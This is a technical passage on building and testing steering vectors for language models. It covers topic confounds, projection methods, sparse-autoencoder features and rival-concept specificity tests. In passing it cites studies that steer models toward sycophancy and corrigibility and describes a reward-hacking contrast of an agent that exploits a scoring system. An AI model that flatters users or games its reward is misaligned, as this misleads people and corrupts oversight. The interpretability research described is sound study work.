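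Matched pairs are hard to build for topic sensitivity because the scale grades the subject itself, from appointments up to matters such as prognosis and fertility, so it is hard to change a query's grade while keeping its topic. For 82% of the most sensitive queries, the researchers had to subtract the average of all grade-0 queries instead, and these were mostly administrative. The topic cluster explained 81% of the variance in the resulting probe's scores, compared with 12% for the medical urgency probe and 22% for the psychological urgency probe. Řeháček and colleagues concluded that the topic sensitivity probe had learned to separate medical from administrative text. It still reached a kappa of 0.49 in new clusters, presumably because that distinction exists there too.

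Their shuffling control missed the problem. When they shuffled the grades across all queries and refitted the probes, performance fell to chance on all three scales, including topic sensitivity. Shuffling only within clusters would have preserved most of the difference in grades between medical and administrative topics, so the topic-sensitivity probe would probably have kept much of its score.

Comparing rewritten queries was more informative. For medical urgency, changing a query's grade while keeping its topic moved the score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing the query did. The ratio was 6.2 for psychological urgency but only 1.9 for topic sensitivity. The score moved in the expected direction in 94–99% of cases for urgency and 78% for topic sensitivity.

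### Comparing vectors from disjoint topics

The user can also build one vector from each of two non-overlapping sets of topics and compute their cosine similarity. If the concept shifts activations the same way in every topic and little else gets into the vectors, they should point in the same direction.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment vectors built from different topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They had four pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then split the other 15 into groups of seven and eight, built a vector from each group and averaged the cosine similarity between the two vectors over 100 random splits. For text by native writers and activations from the last token, the average similarity ranged across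 four models from 0.737 to 0.870 in English, 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba.

Suppose, following the additive model, that each vector is the sum of a part common to both and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the common part. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of r, each has a similarity of √r with the common part. The highest English figure, 0.870, then corresponds to a similarity of 0.93 with the common part, and the lowest Yoruba figure, 0.101, to 0.32.

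Low agreement may have causes other than interference from the topics. Each group had only about 30 pairs, so sampling noise could account for much of it. Differences between writers could also contribute, because different writers had covered different topics. Even at the layer where the vectors had an agreement of only 0.101, a classifier identified sentiment in Yoruba with 62.5% accuracy on new topics.

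*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap using generated stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors built independently for the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Vectors built from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994. The halves contained different stories but overlapped in language, genre and author, so their agreement shows that little sampling noise remained but does not measure confounds.

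A cosine similarity also needs a comparison with other concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes emotion vectors for a speech model, each built from recordings of five of ten speakers. The anger vector had a similarity of 0.65 with the anger vector from the other five speakers, but also 0.60 with their surprise vector. When the vectors came from the same speakers, the shared voices accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions.

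Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared vectors from three sets of questions. They added a hint toward a wrong answer to each question, attributed to a Stanford professor, and contrasted written reasoning that mentioned the hint with reasoning that did not. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors had these cosine similarities:

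| | BBH | GPQA | MMLU | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 0.04 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Random directions would have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the similarity of 0.78 between the GPQA and MMLU vectors is strong agreement. The similarities of 0.91 and 0.72 are less informative, because the vector from all three sets was built partly from the same questions. The BBH vector's disagreement is hard to interpret because it came from layer 3, while the others came from layers 10, 15 and 27.

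These similarities did not predict steering well. The BBH vector also made the model mention the hint more often on MMLU, although the two vectors were nearly at right angles. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the separate sets had similarities of 0.33 to 0.46, but steering had little effect on two of the three sets. Across the three models, the size of the effect depended mainly on which questions Nguyen and colleagues steered on and hardly at all on which questions the vector came from. Similarity between vectors is therefore evidence about what they contain, but users still have to test steering separately.

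### A confound present in every topic

Held-out topics cannot expose a difference that accompanies the concept in every topic. Suppose the formal texts are longer than the informal ones whether they are about law, football or cooking. Let u be the concept direction, q the style direction and w₁ and w₂ the directions of two topics, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Vectors from the two topics might be

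v₁ = 2u + 2q + w₁

v₂ = 2u + 2q + w₂

Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 and their dot product is 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. But each vector's similarity with the concept is only 2/3, or 0.67. Removing the style part would lower the similarity between the vectors to 0.80 and raise their similarity with the concept to 0.89. Increasing the style part's length to 4 would raise the similarity between the vectors to 0.95 and lower their similarity with the concept to 0.44.

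Using more topics would shrink the topic parts of the vectors but not the style part. With very many topics, both vectors would approach 2u + 2q, which has a similarity of 0.71 with the concept. Leave-one-topic-out scoring would not reveal the problem either. On a new topic, the formal texts would again be longer, and the style part would double the gap between the average scores of formal and informal texts. The confound could therefore even improve the AUROC.

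Said and colleagues found an extreme case in AfroLlama's sentiment vectors for Yoruba, computed from activations averaged over tokens. At the layer where vectors built from disjoint topics agreed most, their similarity was 0.943, but the sentiment vector also had a similarity of 0.997 with a direction separating long from short sentences. To exclude such vectors, the study required a similarity with the length direction below 0.15, and no layer met that requirement in this case.

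Frank's test has a similar gap. All of his sensitive prompts concern China's government or politics, while the controls are about other subjects, so a classifier that recognised Chinese politics could also succeed on every held-out topic.

The remedy is to vary the suspected confound and hold out its values, as with topics. Noël's vectors, for example, depended heavily on the framing but hardly at all on the task, so testing only on new tasks would have missed the framing's influence. Nguyen and colleagues varied the hint as well as the questions. If their vector had represented only mentions of a professor, it should not have resembled vectors built with other hints. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four hints gave vectors with similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, while the fourth hint's vector pointed in a different direction.

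Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time when building the vectors, then tested them on the group left out. The median AUROC was always at least 0.993, which is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on any one of these groups. But both story-writing models worked from the same one-sentence description of each pair of concepts. For reward hacking, the description contrasts an agent that earnestly solves a problem with one that exploits the scoring system. If the models also tended to make the first agent hardworking and the second lazy, that difference could appear in all the languages and genres, and none of these tests would detect it.

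## Removing unwanted directions from a finished vector

If a test on new topics or formats exposes a confound, the user can collect better data and rebuild the vector. When that is impractical, a projection may help by removing the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions, or by keeping only that part. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose directions that contain the confound and none of the concept.

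### Subtracting a known topic direction

Let w be the direction of the unwanted topic, scaled to length 1. The dot product wᵀv measures how far v extends along w, so the user subtracts that multiple of w:

v′ = v − w(wᵀv)

The new vector v′ is perpendicular to w. In the earlier 90/20 example, v = 2u + 2.1w, so wᵀv = 2.1 and v′ = 2u, which contains only the concept. The formula removes everything along w, so the user does not need to know how skewed the topic was.

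The user needs an accurate estimate of w, which can come from another difference of means, between texts on the topic and texts on other subjects. Sampling noise in this estimate limits the correction. At the noise level used earlier, 16 texts per side would give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true topic direction is about 0.80. Removing the estimated direction from 2u + 2.1w would leave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the concept direction and 0.32 to the topic direction.

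The texts used to estimate w must also be balanced for the concept. Suppose the user estimates the legal direction from the earlier skewed set of 200 formality texts. About 82% of its legal texts are formal, compared with 11% of its football texts, so the legal average minus the football average is 3w + 1.41u. Removing this direction from v leaves a vector whose cosine similarity is 0.90 with formality and −0.43 with legal content. Steering with it would make a text more formal but also push it away from law. To avoid this, the user can compute the difference between legal and football texts separately for formal and informal texts, then average the two differences.

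### When the concept and the topic overlap

So far, the concept and the topic have been at right angles. But a model may represent formality and law as related, since legal writing is usually formal. Suppose u and w both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Even if the vector is the pure concept direction u, removing the topic changes it to

u′ = u − 0.6w

The squared length of u′ is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so its length is 0.8. Its dot product with u is also 0.64, so its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. Raising α makes up for the lost length but does not restore the direction. In general, an overlap of c leaves a cosine similarity of √(1 − c²), which is 0.95 for an overlap of 0.3 but only 0.44 for an overlap of 0.9.

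Because of this loss, projection can even make a confounded vector less similar to its concept. The table compares three vectors for the same overlap of 0.6, using the 90/20 shares for the skewed data.

| Vector | Cosine similarity with concept | Cosine similarity with topic |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, skewed data | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The same vector after projection | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means, balanced data | 1.00 | 0.60 |

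Balancing the data removes only the skew, while projection also removes the part of the concept that lies along the topic. Averaging the differences within each topic, as described earlier, has the same effect as balancing. Either of these methods is therefore a better fit for a user who wants the model's full concept of formality. Projection may suit a user who is willing to lose some formality to keep legal content out.

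A vector that has zero cosine similarity with the topic direction can still push the output toward the topic, because later layers can respond to the vector in unexpected ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cites earlier findings that making behaviour directions orthogonal does not ensure that the behaviours are independent.

### Removing the main components of ordinary text

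A user who suspects several confounds, or doesn't know which ones to expect, can remove many directions at once. One approach is to run the model on neutral texts, which are unrelated to the concept, and find the principal components of their activations. If the columns of a matrix U are the first k components (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), the corrected vector is

v′ = (I − UUᵀ)v

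This applies the previous formula to each column in turn. It needs no topic labels, and it assumes that the largest differences among neutral texts, such as subject and genre, are not part of the concept. Researchers have used it to clean vectors for emotion and pain, as a later section describes.

The neutral texts need to vary in the confound but not in the concept. Suppose they vary in both, with half of them legal and, independently, half formal. With the step lengths from the earlier examples and no overlap, their activations have a variance of 2.25 along the topic and 1 along the concept, so the topic is the first component and the concept is the second. Removing the first component turns 2u + 2.1w into 2u, but removing both leaves nothing. If none of the neutral texts are legal, no component contains the topic, and it stays in the vector.

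Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same formula with the text of mathematics questions in place of neutral text. They wanted a vector for reflection, in which a model pauses to check its work or change its approach. They started from SEAL, an existing method that finds reflective paragraphs by keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", averages the activations at the start of those paragraphs, and subtracts the average for the other paragraphs. But models tend to reflect at the harder points of a problem, so the difference may also contain the subject and difficulty of the questions.

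To remove this content, Zhuang and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 100 questions without their solutions. They computed the first four principal components of the activations and removed them from the reflection vector. Using only these four components, a classifier could identify which of seven mathematical subjects a question belonged to with 39% accuracy. Its accuracy was 25% when it used the rest of the activation instead. Guessing would give about 14%, so the rest still contained some information about the subject. Removing 16 components would have reduced the accuracy on the rest to 5%, but with a greater risk of removing part of the reflection direction.

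They then steered the model away from reflection while it solved 500 test problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Without steering, it solved 18.2%. The original SEAL vector raised this to 42.6%, and projecting out the question content raised it to 44.2%, a gain of eight problems, or 1.6 points. In a separate check, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across vectors built from random subsets of the reflective paragraphs, so the gain may be due to chance. At half the steering strength, the projected vector did slightly worse than the original (34.2% compared with 34.8%).

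Choosing better examples helped more than projection. Zhuang and colleagues had the model regenerate its text ten times from each point where a keyword had indicated reflection, and kept the 36 of 541 points where reflection recurred at least eight times. With the resulting vector, the model solved 49.6% of the problems, and also projecting out the question content raised this to 50.4%. In this case, mislabelled examples seem to have been a much bigger problem than question content. The test measured only how many problems the model solved, so it is unknown how much unwanted content the projection removed.

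### Contrastive Covariance Steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which uses a set of other concepts to find the unwanted directions. If the texts for many concepts vary along a direction, such as a topic direction, that direction is probably not specific to the target concept. CCS needs texts labelled by concept but not by topic.

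Each concept's texts form a class, and the calculation starts with the average activation μ_c of each class c. The grand mean μ_G is the average of these class averages. Subtracting it from the average of the target class t gives a centred difference of means:

δ_t = μ_t − μ_G

For each class, CCS next computes a scatter matrix, which is an average over the activations h of its texts:

S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

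Σ_c is the covariance within the class. For any unit vector x, xᵀS_cx is the average squared distance of the class's texts from the grand mean along x. This is large if, along x, the texts differ widely from one another or their mean is far from the grand mean.

CCS then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight r that the user chooses:

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

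It looks for k directions, at right angles to one another, along which the target class has much more scatter than the others. With these directions as the columns of a matrix W, the objective is to maximise

tr(WᵀA_tW)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The solution is the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.) The final vector is

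v_t = WWᵀδ_t

This formula keeps only the listed directions, whereas the formula for neutral text removes them. The researchers used between 1 and 32 directions, so the projection also discards the sampling noise in thousands of other dimensions.

### A planted topic

The planted topic skew mentioned earlier was part of a test of CCS. The researchers took ten concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark and used the model's activations to group the instructions in the data into five topic clusters. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

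They compared CCS with the unprojected vector δ_t and with δ_t − w(wᵀδ_t), where w is the planted topic's direction, computed from the true topic labels. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Vector | Score, natural topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine similarity with topic, skewed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred difference of means | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
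| Known topic direction removed | not reported | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew reduced the unprojected vector's score by 46%. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. CCS lost only 12% of its score and closed 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the one with the known direction removed. The vector with the known direction removed scored slightly higher on skewed data than the unprojected vector did on natural data, perhaps because the natural mix also left some topic in the unprojected vector.

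These results are good evidence that projection can remove a strong topic confound without topic labels. But the topics came from clustering activations, which favours topics the model represents clearly. A subtler confound, such as a writer's habits, might be harder to isolate.

The paper's appendices do not specify which classes the researchers skewed. If they had skewed every class equally toward the same cluster, subtracting the grand mean would have cancelled the topic. The similarity of 0.849 therefore means the topic's share in the target class differed from its average share. CCS's success suggests the topic also occurred in other classes, because the method penalises only directions along which those classes have scatter.

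The formulas imply that CCS would keep a topic found only in the target class. Along that topic's direction, the target class has large scatter and the other classes have almost none, so A_t favours that direction just as it favours the concept's.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten classes, and that every target text contains the concept step 2u and 90% of them also contain the topic step 3w. We assume u and w are at right angles, and ignore noise and the other classes' own concepts. The table gives the vector's cosine similarity with the topic before and after CCS, with r = 10 and one direction kept.

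| Topic share in the nine other classes | Before CCS | After CCS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% in all nine | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% in each | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 100% in one, 0% in the rest | 0.76 | 0.38 |

When only the target class contains the topic, CCS makes the confound slightly worse. Adding the topic to just one other class lets CCS remove much of the confound. A user who suspects that a formality vector contains legal content could therefore include a class of informal legal texts. With the topic in 20% of each other class, lowering the weight r to 1 would leave a similarity of 0.69, almost as high as before the projection.

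### How well CCS works on ordinary data

The researchers also compared CCS with six other steering methods on data without a planted confound. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with benchmarks for truthfulness, personality traits, emotions and Wu and colleagues' concepts. CCS scored highest of the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On Wu and colleagues' concepts, which were scored out of 2, it beat the next best steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points. It scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma, but prompting the models for the concept scored 0.97 and 1.03. CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks. In a separate study, 23 people rated 296 responses and ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the automatic judge.

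Part of the lead came from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still led in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its scores on Wu and colleagues' concepts fell by 0.14 to 0.19. The number of other concepts mattered less. In another test, five to ten of them gave most of the benefit, and the score peaked at 20.

On Wu and colleagues' concepts, the projection raised the score of a plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 and that of the centred version by 0.17 to 0.19. These gains could come from removing confounds, since the benchmark's positive and negative texts differ in genre and author. But the projection also removes noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. For 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, tuning set r to 0, which removes the penalty for variation in other classes. CCS then keeps whatever varies most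 in the target class, even if it is a confound.

### Amplifying selected features

Directions can also come from the features of a sparse autoencoder, as in the film review example. Each feature has a fixed direction, and most features are zero for any given text. The sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, approximates the activation.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, introduced a method called SDCV that uses features to clean the activations before computing a vector. It first scores each feature by how well it separates the positive texts from the negative ones:

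score = |average on positives − average on negatives| / (variance on positives + variance on negatives)

SDCV then selects the k features with the highest scores, multiplies their values by a factor m between 10 and 100, and leaves the other features unchanged. It rebuilds all the activations, adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and computes the difference of means as usual. Because the rebuilding step only adds up directions, the new vector is

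v′ = v + (m − 1) · (sum of Δ_j d_j over the selected features)

where d_j is the direction of feature j and Δ_j is the difference between its averages on the positive and negative texts. SDCV therefore deletes nothing from the original vector. It adds so much of the selected features that the rest has less influence on the final direction.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B toward six concepts, using 50 prompts for each. The table shows how much steering increased the share of responses with the desired behaviour, in percentage points.

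| Concept | Llama, plain | Llama, SDCV | Gemma, plain | Gemma, SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The average gain was 6.7 points in Llama but only 1 point in Gemma. With 50 prompts, each response accounts for two points, so most of the gains for individual concepts are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five of m in Llama, which may have given SDCV more chances to do well than the plain vector had. For vectors from trained classifiers, the gains in Llama were 4 to 14 points. Amplifying features outside the selected set usually lowered the success rate, which suggests that the selection favours useful features.

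SDCV is better suited to removing noise than confounds. Its score is high for any feature that differs between the positive and negative texts, so a topic that is more common in the positives can rank above the concept. Suppose two features are always either 0 or 1. A topic feature active in 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives scores 0.7/(0.09 + 0.16) = 2.8, while a concept feature active in 80% and 20% scores 0.6/(0.16 + 0.16) = 1.9. If SDCV selected the topic feature, it would multiply the confound by m. The user would have to inspect the selected features and exclude those for the topic, or balance the data first.

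### Splitting a vector into components

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a small sparse autoencoder on activation differences to find out what a vector contains. Each difference is a token's activation from the positive texts minus the most similar activation from a batch of negative texts. If the two tokens are alike, much of the information about the token itself cancels, leaving mainly the difference in context.

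Their autoencoder has only 16 components, and about four are active for any one difference. To interpret a component, they steer the model with its direction and ask a language model to describe what changed in the responses. They then discard components that are unrelated to the positive texts, do not match their own descriptions, or duplicate other components.

For one vector, they used biomedical questions and answers as positive texts and general instructions and responses as negative texts. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, they obtained four components, representing cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. A user who wanted a vector for medical treatment could leave out the research component, which would be a confound.

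The 16 components together account for most of the original vector. When the researchers passed the difference of means through the autoencoder, the rebuilt vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. But the components they kept after filtering do not cover everything in the data, and another training run produced similar but not identical ones.

They also tested whether each component had a more consistent effect than the original difference-of-means vector. For each of 128 instructions, a language model named the main concept that steering had added to the response. The researchers turned these concepts into text embeddings and averaged the cosine similarities between them, so a higher score meant a more uniform effect. Across two datasets, two models and two layers, the components had a higher average score than the original vector in seven of eight cases. For the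 biomedical vector in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, the original scored 0.176 and the components averaged 0.455. In the exception, the original vector scored 0.504 because it already represented mostly cyberattacks, and the components averaged 0.438.

The filtering accounts for part of this gain. When randomly chosen activation differences replaced the components, those that passed the same filter still scored higher than the difference of means in five of seven cases. But only 13 random differences passed across all the settings, compared with 36 autoencoder components, and the components scored higher in six of the seven cases.

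Singular value decomposition, a simpler method related to principal component analysis, gave directions with similar consistency to the autoencoder's and scored higher in five of the eight cases. The two methods found different concepts, though, and only the autoencoder produced steadily finer ones as the number of components increased. In one setting, going from 16 to 128 components raised the number that survived filtering from 7 to 33.

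The user can remove an unwanted component, once identified, with the first formula in this section. When the researchers removed a component that worked against a vector's intended effect, the effect became stronger, mainly at the earlier of the two layers they tested. Removal can still take out part of what the user wants to keep, since the components need not be at right angles to one another.

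This approach can reveal confounds the user had not thought of, but it requires much more data than a difference of means. The researchers used 8,192 prompts with responses for each side. The approach also requires the confound to vary separately from the concept. If every formal text in the data were also long, the autoencoder could represent formality and length as one component, and removing that component would remove both.

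## Testing whether steering moves the named concept or its neighbours

Better data and projection change what a vector contains, but a user also needs to know what the vector does to the output. The formality vector built from legal letters and football messages would make an invitation more formal but also more like a legal letter, and it would still pass a test that scored only formality. The user can catch this problem only by comparing the vector with something else, and the choice of comparison determines which explanations the test can rule out.

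### What unsteered and random baselines can show

The simplest test compares the steered model with the same model at α = 0. If the steered responses are more formal, the vector affects formality. The next test replaces v with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector leaves formality unchanged, the effect depends on the direction of v rather than on disturbing the model in general.

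The confounded formality vector would pass both tests. Suppose its effect on the formality score is f + g, where f comes from the vector's formality component and g from its legal content, which also makes text sound formal. A random direction contains almost none of either, so subtracting the random direction's effect still leaves about f + g.

Comparing a vector with random ones is also a weak test, because a vector can have a much larger effect than a random one and still change the wrong behaviour. In a small control in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, random directions changed a judge's scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The vectors in that study had typical side effects of 0.20 to 0.25, about 30 times as large.

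### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, replaced the random vector with one built for a rival concept. Their two concepts were ethical theories. Kantian deontology judges acts by the rules behind them, and act utilitarianism judges them by how much welfare results. The test has four steps:

1. Build a vector for each concept with the same recipe and the same situations.
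2. Steer the model with each vector in turn, and score every response for both concepts.
3. Calculate how much higher each concept scores with its own vector than with its rival's.
4. Ask for each concept in an ordinary prompt, and check that this raises its score and lowers its rival's.

Let Y_K(v_U) be the Kantian score of a response steered with the utilitarian vector, and so on. The specificity of each vector is

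Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Suppose both scores are 0.50 without steering. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.80 and the utilitarian score to 0.70, while the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.75. Each vector raises its own score by at least 0.25, but its specificity is only 0.05 because the other vector raises that score almost as much.

Xu and Sun report the average of the two specificities because one vector may be stronger than the other. For example, if neither vector contains anything specific to its framework but the Kantian one is 20% stronger, Spec(K) might be 0.06 and Spec(U) −0.04. Their average, 0.01, is much closer to the true value of zero.

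For each framework, the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each response 0 to 2 points on each of three criteria: the standard it used, how it applied that standard to the situation, and how well this supported its conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun count an average specificity of at least 1/12, or half a rubric point, as useful.

A specificity near zero could also come from an experiment too noisy to detect a real effect. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test, which classifies a pair of vectors as below the margin only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its specificity is under 1/12. They also required the same result from a second test suited to small samples.

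The prompts in the last step are a positive control. If they failed to separate the two scores, the rubric or the model might be unable to distinguish the frameworks, and we could not conclude anything about the vectors from a low specificity.

### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

Xu and Sun posed 64 moral dilemmas to three models. Each prompt asked either for a decision with reasons or for a decision under a named and defined framework. They recorded the last prompt token's activation at layer 20 of 32 and computed vectors from the differences in three ways: the mean, the first principal direction and a trained classifier. They then steered the models at two strengths on eight new dilemmas, and repeated the test on 24 more using the difference-of-means vectors at the higher strength.

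The table compares steering with prompting. A prompt's selectivity is the rise in its own framework's score minus the rise in the rival's. The average specificity of two vectors equals their average selectivity, so the two measures are on the same scale.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of prompts that name the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on specificity, eight dilemmas | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
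| Average specificity, all 32 dilemmas | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Identical responses from the two vectors, weaker setting | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical responses from the two vectors, stronger setting | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Every combination of method and strength fell below the margin in all three models. The identical responses support this without relying on a judge, because identical texts must get the same score. Using a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same classifications, although its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34).

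One dilemma concerned a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. OLMo's unsteered answer, to talk to the student and follow school policy, scored 0.83 for both frameworks. Prompting it to use Kantian reasoning changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector changed a few words of the answer and left both scores at 0.83.

This example also exposes a weakness of the main experiment. Its vectors had little effect of any kind, and two vectors that barely steer will look interchangeable whatever they contain. Even at the stronger setting, the vectors were only a sixth to a half as long as the average activation difference that the instruction produces. In 14 of 15 cases, the total change in the two scores was itself below 1/12. In Qwen, most of the identical responses also matched the unsteered response.

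The follow-up experiments with longer vectors are more informative. They also included a pair of vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone. The table gives the average specificity of each pair.

| Pair of vectors and length | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, named and defined, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Frameworks, named and defined, double length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
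| Frameworks, only named, natural length | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tones, only named, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, only named, double length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At double length, the tone vectors passed the test in every model, so a steering vector can pass it. Each one moved the text toward its own tone. The framework vectors passed only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it more. At double length, steering OLMo with them also damaged the quality of the responses beyond Xu and Sun's limit.

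The gap between frameworks and tones is less clear at natural length. When the instructions used to make both kinds of vector only named the target, the specificities were 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08 for frameworks and 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11 for tones. Xu and Sun did not test the name-only framework vectors at double length, so part of the large gap at that length could come from the wording of the instructions. The double-length framework results for Llama and Qwen were too uncertain to count as below the margin, so the evidence for complete interchangeability comes mostly from weaker steering.

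### How cosine similarity limits specificity

The two framework vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. To see how this limits specificity, we can split each vector into a shared part s and a separating part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the two vectors and d is half their difference. If both vectors have length r and their cosine similarity is c, the squared length of their difference is 2r²(1 − c). Halving the difference gives d a length of

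r√((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.875, this is r√0.0625 = 0.25r. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, the shared part cancels out of the average specificity, and the pair of vectors has a quarter of the selectivity of a vector of the same length along d. For example, if steering along d had a selectivity of 0.4, the original pair would have an average specificity of 0.1.

| Cosine similarity of rival vectors | Part of the length available along d | Part of the squared length |
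|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.875 | 0.25 | 6.25% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| −1 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the three models, the separating part made up only 5–8% of a framework vector's squared length. For the two tone vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.5, it made up 25–40%. At a cosine similarity of 0.875, quadrupling α would compensate for the small separating part, but it would also quadruple the much larger shared part.

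The shared part seems to represent a request to apply a framework. It was more similar to the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework than to that of adding an unrelated paragraph of the same length. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. It is not confined to ethics, since it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective. This is the problem described earlier, where adding an instruction to only one side of a contrast leaves the effect of receiving an instruction in the vector.

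On its own, the shared part moved responses toward the Kantian side by a seventh to a third of the effect of prompting. A random direction of the same length also did this, by about a tenth, because it lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian one unchanged. A researcher who built only the Kantian vector might have concluded that it was selective, even after scoring both frameworks. Testing the utilitarian vector as well reveals the mistake, because it also moves responses toward the Kantian side.

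Using the rival framework as the negative side of the contrast removes the shared part and leaves a vector along d. At its natural length, this vector had about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting, which was no more than a random direction had. Longer versions reached a quarter to four tenths of prompting's selectivity before the responses became noticeably less coherent or accurate, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction.

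A poor estimate of d does not fully explain the low ceiling. Xu and Sun also steered with the exact difference between the model's activations for the same dilemma under the two instructions, and this did no better than the average difference. Replacing the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a prompted run reproduced the prediction for the next token, but at most 2% of prompting's selectivity over the full response. They concluded that the model keeps drawing on the instruction's tokens, which steering does not supply. Removing the confound made the vector more specific but could not make it as effective as a prompt.

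### Rival and reversed directions in other studies

Two rival concepts may be much easier to tell apart when they are concrete. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice, on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each concept's vector was the average activation for a few sentences about the concept minus the average for ten neutral sentences.

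They steered neutral prompts that began with phrases such as "My favourite" and compared the probabilities of words for the two concepts in a pair:

log p(target words) − log p(rival words)

The test required the target's vector to raise this difference, the rival's vector to lower it, and five random directions to do neither. The second requirement detects a model that drifts toward one of the two concepts whenever someone steers it, as the ethics models drifted toward Kantian answers.

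In the 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 71–100% of the concepts passed. The rates in the five larger models ranged from 38% to 92%, but Wu, Zhao and Chen searched fewer layers and strengths in those, so the two ranges are not comparable. Steering generally had a stronger effect for concrete concepts than for abstract ones. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstractions.

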